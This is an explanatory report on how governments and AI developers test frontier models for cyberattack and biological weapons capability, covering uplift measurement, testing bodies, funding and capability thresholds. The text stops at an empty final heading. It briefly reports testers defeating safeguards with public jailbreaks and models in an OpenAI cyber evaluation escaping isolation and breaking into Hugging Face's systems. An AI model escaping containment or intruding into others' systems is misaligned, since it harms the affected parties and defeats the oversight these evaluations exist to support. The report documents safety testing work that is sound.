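# Government and developer testing of AI models for cyberattack and biological weapons capability: who runs the tests and what they decide

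## What capability evaluations are and why cyberattack and biology are tested

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests on their most powerful models, usually before release, and some governments run their own. The tests focus most closely on whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone else do so, and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute.

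### Ability, safeguards and effort

Capability evaluators test what a model could do for a determined user, including things it would normally refuse to do. Their tests don't show how the model will behave in ordinary use.

Developers limit misuse with safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), check who holds an account and monitor use. When a model refuses a request, a tester cannot tell whether it has the skill to do the task. A developer may therefore give testers a safeguards-off model, a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.

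The difference matters because users can get past safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that in 2024 American testers defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into answering). British testers found that they could do so routinely. A June 2024 forum post about the model's predecessor, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, had already argued that an evaluator with shallow access may miss abilities that users later find with more time and newer techniques. The post's claim that the UK institute had such shallow access was only an inference from Anthropic's silence, but the general point does not depend on it.

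Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. A failed test is weaker evidence than a success because the model might do better with different tools or more computing. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, it had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. In their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that their test runs cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so the results might understate the model's ability. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on computing changed both the measured capability and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving.

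### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. If a courier delivers 40 parcels a day with a paper map and 60 with a new navigation device, the device's uplift is 20 parcels a day. If the courier's phone already had a free map, the device may have added nothing.

The word has a looser life elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual sense in AI safety as an increase in human capability that comes from access to AI, with attention to the risk it creates, and notes that other researchers use the word for any gain in performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

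U = HAI / H

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well.

The result of the comparison then depends on what the people without the model may use. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 100 novices use a new model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and 30 succeed. Three other groups of 100 try the same task with other resources.

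| What the comparison group may use | Successes out of 100 | Uplift ratio | Extra successes with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| Textbooks and a search engine | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| Textbooks, a search engine and an older public model | 27 | 1.1 | 3 |

The same 30 people succeeded in every row, but the new model looks alarming when compared with textbooks and nearly harmless when compared with what anyone could use last month. The bottom row is the natural choice for deciding whether to release one more model, because it isolates what that release would add. But it can miss a gradual increase. If five models in a row each score 1.2 against the one before, no single release looks serious, yet the fifth scores about 2.5 against the original starting point. To see that increase, testers have to keep an older baseline fixed.

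The ratio can also mislead when the task is too easy or too hard. If 80 of 100 people succeed unaided, it cannot rise above 1.25 however good the model is. Researchers have met this problem in practice: in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025)

In one study, volunteers without an AI system mostly completed the laboratory protocol anyway. The study recommends first defining who the attacker is, then choosing the task and its constraints to fit. When success is rare, a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives a ratio of 5, but 995 people still fail, so readers need both success rates as well as the ratio.

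Several experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, said that participants' results also depend heavily on how well they use AI tools, and most thought that safety studies should train participants or recruit people who already know such tools. Some participants who have a model forget that they are also allowed to search the internet, which makes the model look less useful than it is.

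### Why these two domains

Many impressive AI skills are not dangerous. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. Musheno compares each attacker to someone on a partly built ladder below a gate. The rungs already in place are the attacker's money, equipment, materials and training, and AI may supply some of the missing ones.

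Nuclear weapons get less attention here, although the harm would be at least as severe, because a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. Scarce expertise is a larger part of the barrier to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model can provide that expertise. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, accordingly listed the ability to "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker" among the properties the institute would test.

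The cyber danger is already visible. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) in November, senators wrote that AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and that governments and companies had shut down sites to repair them. Organisations can take weeks or months to test and install such repairs, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws a model finds. The case for testing biology rests more on the scale of the possible harm. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* summarises an international expert review, which found that models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments. The review also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because producing a weapon is difficult in practice.

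Developers cannot solve the problem by removing dangerous skills from models, because defenders and doctors need the same skills. The senators who described the PHP flaws also asked for AI tools that find and repair vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Similarly, a model that helps with work on pathogens may speed up the development of a treatment. Testers therefore have to work out who gains from an ability and by how much, and they cannot tell this from a high score alone.

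### Direct tests and indirect ones

A cyberattack happens on computers, so testers can watch a model attempt one. In a capture-the-flag task, for instance, the model must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a program can check the answer. However, a safe test cannot fully reproduce a classified network or a real crisis. Direct testing is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

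Testers cannot let a model try to make a biological weapon, so they use proxies, such as question sets, or study people doing harmless laboratory work. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI drew on LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research, partly because its creators had recorded how PhD-level experts scored. US AISI and UK AISI reported that without tools the model scored well below the experts in every category tested except questions about reading tables. With software tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Answering such questions is a real skill, but any conclusion about handling a pathogen has to be inferred from it.

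Two studies that CSIS describes show how wide the gap can be. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds exaggerate the difference when read as rates. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 82% with the model. In the other study, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multistage task. Musheno takes the first result as evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything, which seems right. The second result doesn't prove safety, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and the models in it are now well over a year old.

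### From threshold to publication

A developer or government first sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it commits to act. Outside testers then negotiate access to the unreleased model, often for a short period, run their tests, and check the results for faults. During the Claude 3.5 Sonnet exercise, staff tried out the tasks on a development set, read the results by hand, and fixed prompts and environments before the full run. They still found a few bugs in the tasks afterwards. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and with what safeguards, and publishes some account of the evidence.

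Anthropic (2026) followed this pattern in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanied the model in June. The thresholds come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety commitments. For example, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it scored below a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on every automated test.

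The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not label any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The two institutes attached a similar disclaimer to their 2024 report, which they called a partial assessment at one point in time.

### From safety to security, 2023 to 2025

The UK and US institutes both date from the week of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced on 2 November that the existing Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent body to test models before and after release. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also released during the summit, set out plans for a counterpart inside NIST. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and the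 UK institute published its first technical results that May.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes next tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that this was the first time the institutes had shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests. The tests covered biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the October release and published results in November. In December they published results for o1, without a safeguards section. Each institute used its own cyber tasks and compared the new model with several existing ones.

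| Cyber tasks solved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

The o1 model scored ten points higher than the comparison models on the US tasks and ten points lower on the UK tasks. Small samples explain some of this difference. With 40 challenges, solving one more raises a score from 32.5% to 35%, and the standard error on such a score is about seven points. NIST judged o1 largely similar to the comparison models, except on three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. The UK institute withheld its biology findings on both occasions.

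In February 2025 the UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". That was true of the weapons and cyber tests, which had been planned from the start, but the 2023 plan had also included bias and other social harms.

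The U.S. AI Safety Institute became CAISI on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said it would make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie's reading fits cyber and biological testing better, since the new mandate named both subjects, but Carvao's fits the rest of the statement, in which Lutnick attacked past regulation and told CAISI to resist "burdensome" foreign rules.

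## Which public bodies, developers and outside specialists run the tests

AI developers run most capability evaluations themselves, and a few companies and nonprofits write many of the tests that developers and the British and American institutes use. Since June 2026, three more US agencies have had a role in cyber testing: the Treasury Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. The US government has set up nothing comparable for biological testing.

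| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Staff and budget | What it tests | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary's decision, no statute | About $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Cyber, biology and chemical weapons, mostly unclassified | Commerce, other agencies, developers and, informally, the White House |
| NSA (US) | Defense Department | June 2026 executive order | Classified | Cyber, classified | White House, military and civilian agencies |
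| Treasury (US) | Cabinet department | June 2026 executive order | Not disclosed | Cyber, as co-designer of the classified test | White House, banks |
| CISA (US) | Department of Homeland Security | June 2026 executive order for its testing role | Staff cut by a third | Cyber, as co-designer of the classified test | Civilian agencies, operators of critical infrastructure |
| AISI (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers' decision, no statute | Over 100 technical staff, about $80 million a year | Cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards, loss of control | Ministers, allied governments, developers |
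| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision and the EU's AI Act | More than 125 staff, most of them not testers | Both domains, with help from contractors | The Commission, which enforces the Act |

### CAISI's mandate and money

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the centre's published work uses the older abbreviation.

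According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the renamed centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and it still focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, as it did in 2025. It also compares American and foreign systems, looks for backdoors in foreign ones, and writes guidance for other testers. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a draft on measuring uplift to public comment until 22 February 2027.

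CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some before the models were released and some after, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say how many covered biology. It also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined two developers that had agreed earlier. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, names those two as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from August 2024.

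Other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Its members regularly give feedback on the tests, and evaluators from across government may take part. When the taskforce began in November 2024, it included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. It gives CAISI knowledge that a standards agency lacks, but has no budget or testing staff of its own.

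The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that no statute authorises CAISI, so a commerce secretary can reshape it without asking Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously passed a bill to write the centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 and limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

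Published figures for the current budget range from $10 million to $15 million because they count different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave $11.0 million as the base and said the administration had requested $28.0 million for 2027. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

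IFP estimated what the centre would need by talking to evaluation organisations and comparing staff levels. It estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. IFP calculated that a minimal centre, able to run basic evaluations of American and foreign models, would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has assigned it would cost $84 million. The 2027 request would therefore pay for roughly the minimal version. IFP was arguing for more money, but its upper figure is close to what Britain already spends.

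The centre has also lacked steady leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that one director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more specific account in October, in which three senior CAISI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

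Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the risk to independence is greater because no statute protects the centre.

### The classified cyber tests

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the main role in cyber testing to other agencies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter that the order directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark, used to measure a model's cyber ability and determine whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The order applies that label to models with advanced cyber capability.

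Lawyers and analysts differ on how much say NIST has in the benchmark. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* lists it among the bodies that must develop the benchmark, while the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's role as consultative. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) treats the NSA as the agency in charge because it administers the benchmark, and calls the choice of the NSA significant for the evaluation of commercial products. Under all three readings, NIST's civilian centre, which has completed more than 40 evaluations, does not lead the government's main cyber test.

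The argument for having the NSA run tests is that it knows how real attackers work and can use classified examples, so its tests can be closer to actual operations than any a civilian agency could publish. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check its methods. When the NSA's deputy director spoke about the programme in August, he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By then the White House had finished the framework, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a set of cybersecurity assessments that developers may decline.

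The other two agencies have less to contribute. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also argues that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, weeks after its release in April. CISA can therefore help decide what a test should protect, but it would struggle to run one.

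CAISI, the NSA and CISA have since worked together on at least one related problem, AI agents that act beyond their instructions during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for such cases. The NSA contributed through its Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Treasury was not an author.

### Who covers biology in the US government

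No US body has a mandate for biological testing equivalent to the NSA's for cyber testing. CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity, and the 2027 budget request mentions chemical and biological threats, but the centre leads only unclassified evaluations. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments but do not make anyone responsible for it.

President Biden tried to fill this gap with a national security memorandum in October 2024. He called for classified evaluations of whether models could worsen chemical and biological threats, and told the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute that became CAISI to draw up a plan for them. The June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities.

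The Energy Department's laboratories have much of the relevant expertise. They employ biologists, run secure facilities and do classified work, mainly on nuclear weapons. Their public role so far is to supply skills and facilities for other organizations' evaluations. Los Alamos announced a partnership with OpenAI in July 2024 to study how people could safely use AI models in biological laboratory work, and the laboratories also supply experts to the TRAINS Taskforce. IFP expects the government to develop evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in partnership with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security, because CAISI would not have enough specialists.

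CAISI buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025, it awarded a research contract to SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs biological tests for AI. Contracting is cheaper than hiring a team of virologists, but a contractor normally works on the questions in its contract, while an agency with a standing mandate would have to keep monitoring models as they change.

### The UK institute and its partners

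Britain's AI Security Institute covers both cyberattack and biological weapons capability. It says it has over 100 technical staff, up from about 30 researchers in May 2024, and it aims to inform policymakers, work with developers and share findings with allies. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of total government spending.

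AISI can turn to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, for cyber expertise. AISI has published advice with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI, and research on whether the software industry's system for reporting flaws could work for AI safeguards. In this published work, AISI tests the models and the NCSC helps turn the findings into advice for organisations under attack. The American arrangement is nearly the reverse, with an intelligence agency running the main test.

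AISI is more open about cyber than about biology. It has published cyber results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its two biology posts in October 2026 were about ways to limit misuse. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard, but might not last once users retrain the model. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the originals less effective.

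### The EU, other national institutes and China

The EU AI Office is a regulator inside the European Commission, with legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. It relies on outside help for much of its technical testing. In 2025 it sought contractors to assess risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with contracts worth about €9 million in total. SecureBio is part of a group supplying the biological evaluations.

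Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia have also set up or designated AI safety institutes. Canada's has the same abbreviation as the American one, CAISI. These bodies mostly work on guidance, shared methods and research, and none has a public record of testing unreleased models for weapons risks comparable to the British or American record. For a government with a small institute, partnership is the realistic way to get evidence. AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings and evaluation practice, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI security the following month.

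Several of these governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members agree on methods, but the network does not certify models. In 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, but not biology. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practice. Cyber tasks suit joint exercises because one country can send another a simulated target, while governments are much warier of sharing test questions about pathogens.

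China has no single public equivalent of CAISI or AISI. The closest is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models that covered cyberattack and biological and chemical risk. It found that no model had reached its warning level for cyberattack, but it could not rule out that most had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risk. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, also runs AI safety benchmarks, which focus more on harmful content. Neither is known to test models before release the way the British and American institutes do.

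Foreign governments also test Chinese models, usually after the models are available to download. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it less capable than the leading closed American models.

### The developers' own teams

Developers can test a model earliest and most often, including repeatedly during training. They can also create a version without safeguards whenever they need one, and give the model far more computing than an outside tester could afford. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's Preparedness team are the best-known groups doing this work. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI run comparable evaluations under various names.

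By the end of 2025, all six companies had published safety frameworks that listed both cyberattack and biological weapons among the risks they assess. Under its policy at that time, Anthropic set formal thresholds for biology but only tracked cyber ability. The frameworks describe what companies have promised to examine, but contain little about the size of their teams or the depth of their tests. Companies seldom disclose these details in a form that allows comparison.

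Outside checks on these teams are uneven. Five of the six developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Microsoft agreement covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and researching how society can withstand misuse. Neither set of announcements included Meta, so the public evidence about its models came more from its own work and from tests after release.

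A developer's internal testers work for the company that wants to sell the model. Their results can still be sound, and a candid internal team may know more than any outside tester. But the company decides how much time the team gets before a launch, and someone who reads only the final report cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a rushed test.

### Outside specialists and who pays them

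SecureBio plays an unusually large role in biological testing. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead the nonprofit's AI work, write in *2025 in Review* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations in model reports or risk frameworks. Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that compares models with human experts. It also keeps several question sets private and has built tests in which AI agents carry out parts of a biological workflow, including using protein design tools. In those tests, the agents could operate the tools but applied their knowledge inconsistently over longer tasks.

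The nonprofit SecureBio has received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Mueller and Donoughe also list grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", apparently the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several developers, assesses their models before release, and holds the government contracts in Washington and Brussels. It has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics so that they can remove such material from training data.

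This mixture has made SecureBio's tests widely available, and its staff see how developers use them. It also means that one supplier advises regulators, sells to the companies those regulators oversee, and helps reduce the abilities that its own tests measure. The technical risk may be more serious than the financial one. If SecureBio's questions miss an important skill, all the developers and governments that use them will miss it too, and their matching results will look like independent confirmation.

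Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, builds hacking challenges and simulated networks for cyber testing by developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. It earns money from this work and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Irregular and AISI found that testers will underestimate what recent models can do unless they give them large token budgets, which let a model read and write a lot of text in each attempt.

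RAND, a nonprofit research institute that gets much of its income from the US government, contributes studies of attackers and policy. In a 2024 exercise, its researchers asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models it used are now far out of date, but the exercise assessed whole attack plans, which a question set cannot do. RAND has less to sell to developers than SecureBio or Irregular does, though government and philanthropic funders still influence what it studies.

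Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, supplies a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, selected by experts and checked by PhD-level reviewers. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged around 50% accuracy, with the best reaching about 67%. Models often answered even after recognising that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and their willingness to answer did not match the balance of risk and benefit.

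Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025 and published this first benchmark in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject. They work under a cooperative research agreement, which lets an agency contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner, so Scale bears its own costs. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests for any field the government cares about. That is an attractive offer to an agency with $10 million a year. However, Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and so part-owns a company that writes a government test of such models.

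### Overlaps and gaps

Cyber testing of prominent models overlaps heavily. The developer, a contractor, AISI, CAISI and the NSA may all test a leading American model. CAISI and AISI have also both measured the cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of this overlap is useful. The two institutes' results for o1 conflicted, for example, which a single tester would have missed. Repetition adds less when testers use the same public challenges or the same supplier.

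Open models receive much less attention. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had left them out of its voluntary framework, which applies only to closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. CAISI and AISI still test open-weight models after release, but by then a dangerous one cannot be recalled. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

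The least-covered question in biology is how much a model helps an expert. Mueller and Donoughe call this the most challenging of the hard cases they plan to study in 2026. Participants in a novice trial mostly fail without help, whereas an expert may need the model for only one difficult step. Few people are qualified to take part in an expert trial or judge the result. Most government tests of chatbots and agents also do not cover specialised biological models, which design proteins and do not answer questions in ordinary language. AISI and SecureBio have begun to study these models, but no government has given anyone a standing duty to test them before release.

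## Setting the capability thresholds before testing

AI developers have written most of the public capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to act. These thresholds are in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that link test results to safeguards and release decisions. Developers set the thresholds before they know a model's score because afterwards they have reasons to set them too high. By then they have paid for the training and may have promised customers a launch. Medical researchers register in advance how they will judge a drug trial's success for much the same reason.

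Setting thresholds early also gives developers time to build safeguards. Good classifiers can take months to build and test, so a developer that waits for a dangerous model before deciding what counts as dangerous must either delay the release or go ahead without that protection. Testers also need a threshold to judge whether a result, such as a score of 45% on a set of hacking tasks, is high enough to matter.

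### What a threshold must specify

A usable threshold specifies who the model helps, with what task, by how much, and what action follows. "Helps with biological weapons" is too vague because a model that helps a science graduate a great deal may not help a state laboratory at all. The task matters because explaining one step of a process is much easier than guiding someone through all of it. The amount of help must be more than trivial, since a search engine also helps a little. The action must be specified because otherwise reaching the threshold has no set consequence.

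Developers can set a threshold by working backwards from the harm. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need for that to happen. This method only covers routes to harm that someone has thought of. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped "unknown unknowns" as a category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that revising a framework once a new danger is known does not replace planning for dangers nobody has identified.

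### The thresholds compared

The Anthropic entries below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose levels the company was still applying in August 2026. The Google DeepMind entries follow the September 2025 wording of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 of the framework (2026), published in April, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

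| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | Task | Size of the help | Action triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Significant | Classifiers, access controls, monitoring, protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a scarce world-leading specialist | At least the same protections over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
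| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful, compared with 2021 tools | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Makes it possible | Safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Attack reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws | Removes a bottleneck to larger operations | Safeguards before release |
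| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody needed beyond setting a goal | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems | Full automation | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, biology and related weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out reference scenarios for an attack | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards and a recommended level of security |
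| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Carry out high-impact cyberattacks | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards and a recommended level of security |

Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same lower threshold for biological weapons capability. Both ask whether a model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, so one well-designed study could inform both companies' decisions. Their upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI includes a model that completes the work itself through connected equipment, while Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

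Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The blogger thezvi calls this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic's conduct supports him. The company explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it had withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Shared practice on cyber thresholds is also new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its first technical report on applying frontier AI frameworks to a single kind of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, in February 2026.

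Meta, Microsoft and xAI set different kinds of thresholds in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta reserved its highest level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and committed to stopping development if it could not reduce the risk. Microsoft graded models from low to critical in each domain and required further review and safeguards for the top two grades. xAI's limit was that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This tests a model's safeguards, so even a very capable model could meet the limit.

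### Absolute ability or added risk

A developer can define a threshold by what a model enables people to do, or by what it enables beyond models already available. The second approach can miss a large increase in capability that builds up in small steps over several releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Uplift studies with a moving baseline can have the same problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI each use a fixed baseline from the past, so a rival's new release does not move the baseline. Anthropic compares its model with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. But the comparison becomes harder to run each year, because volunteers in a control group now find AI answers in ordinary search results.

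The argument for counting only added risk is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equivalent. Anthropic allows this argument only later, when it decides whether to proceed. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and justifies proceeding partly because its own share is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, how that analysis affected the decision, the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must then approve the risk report. It seems better to assess how dangerous a model is separately from whether to release it, because readers can then see the danger even when the company has a reason to release the model.

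### A score or expert judgement

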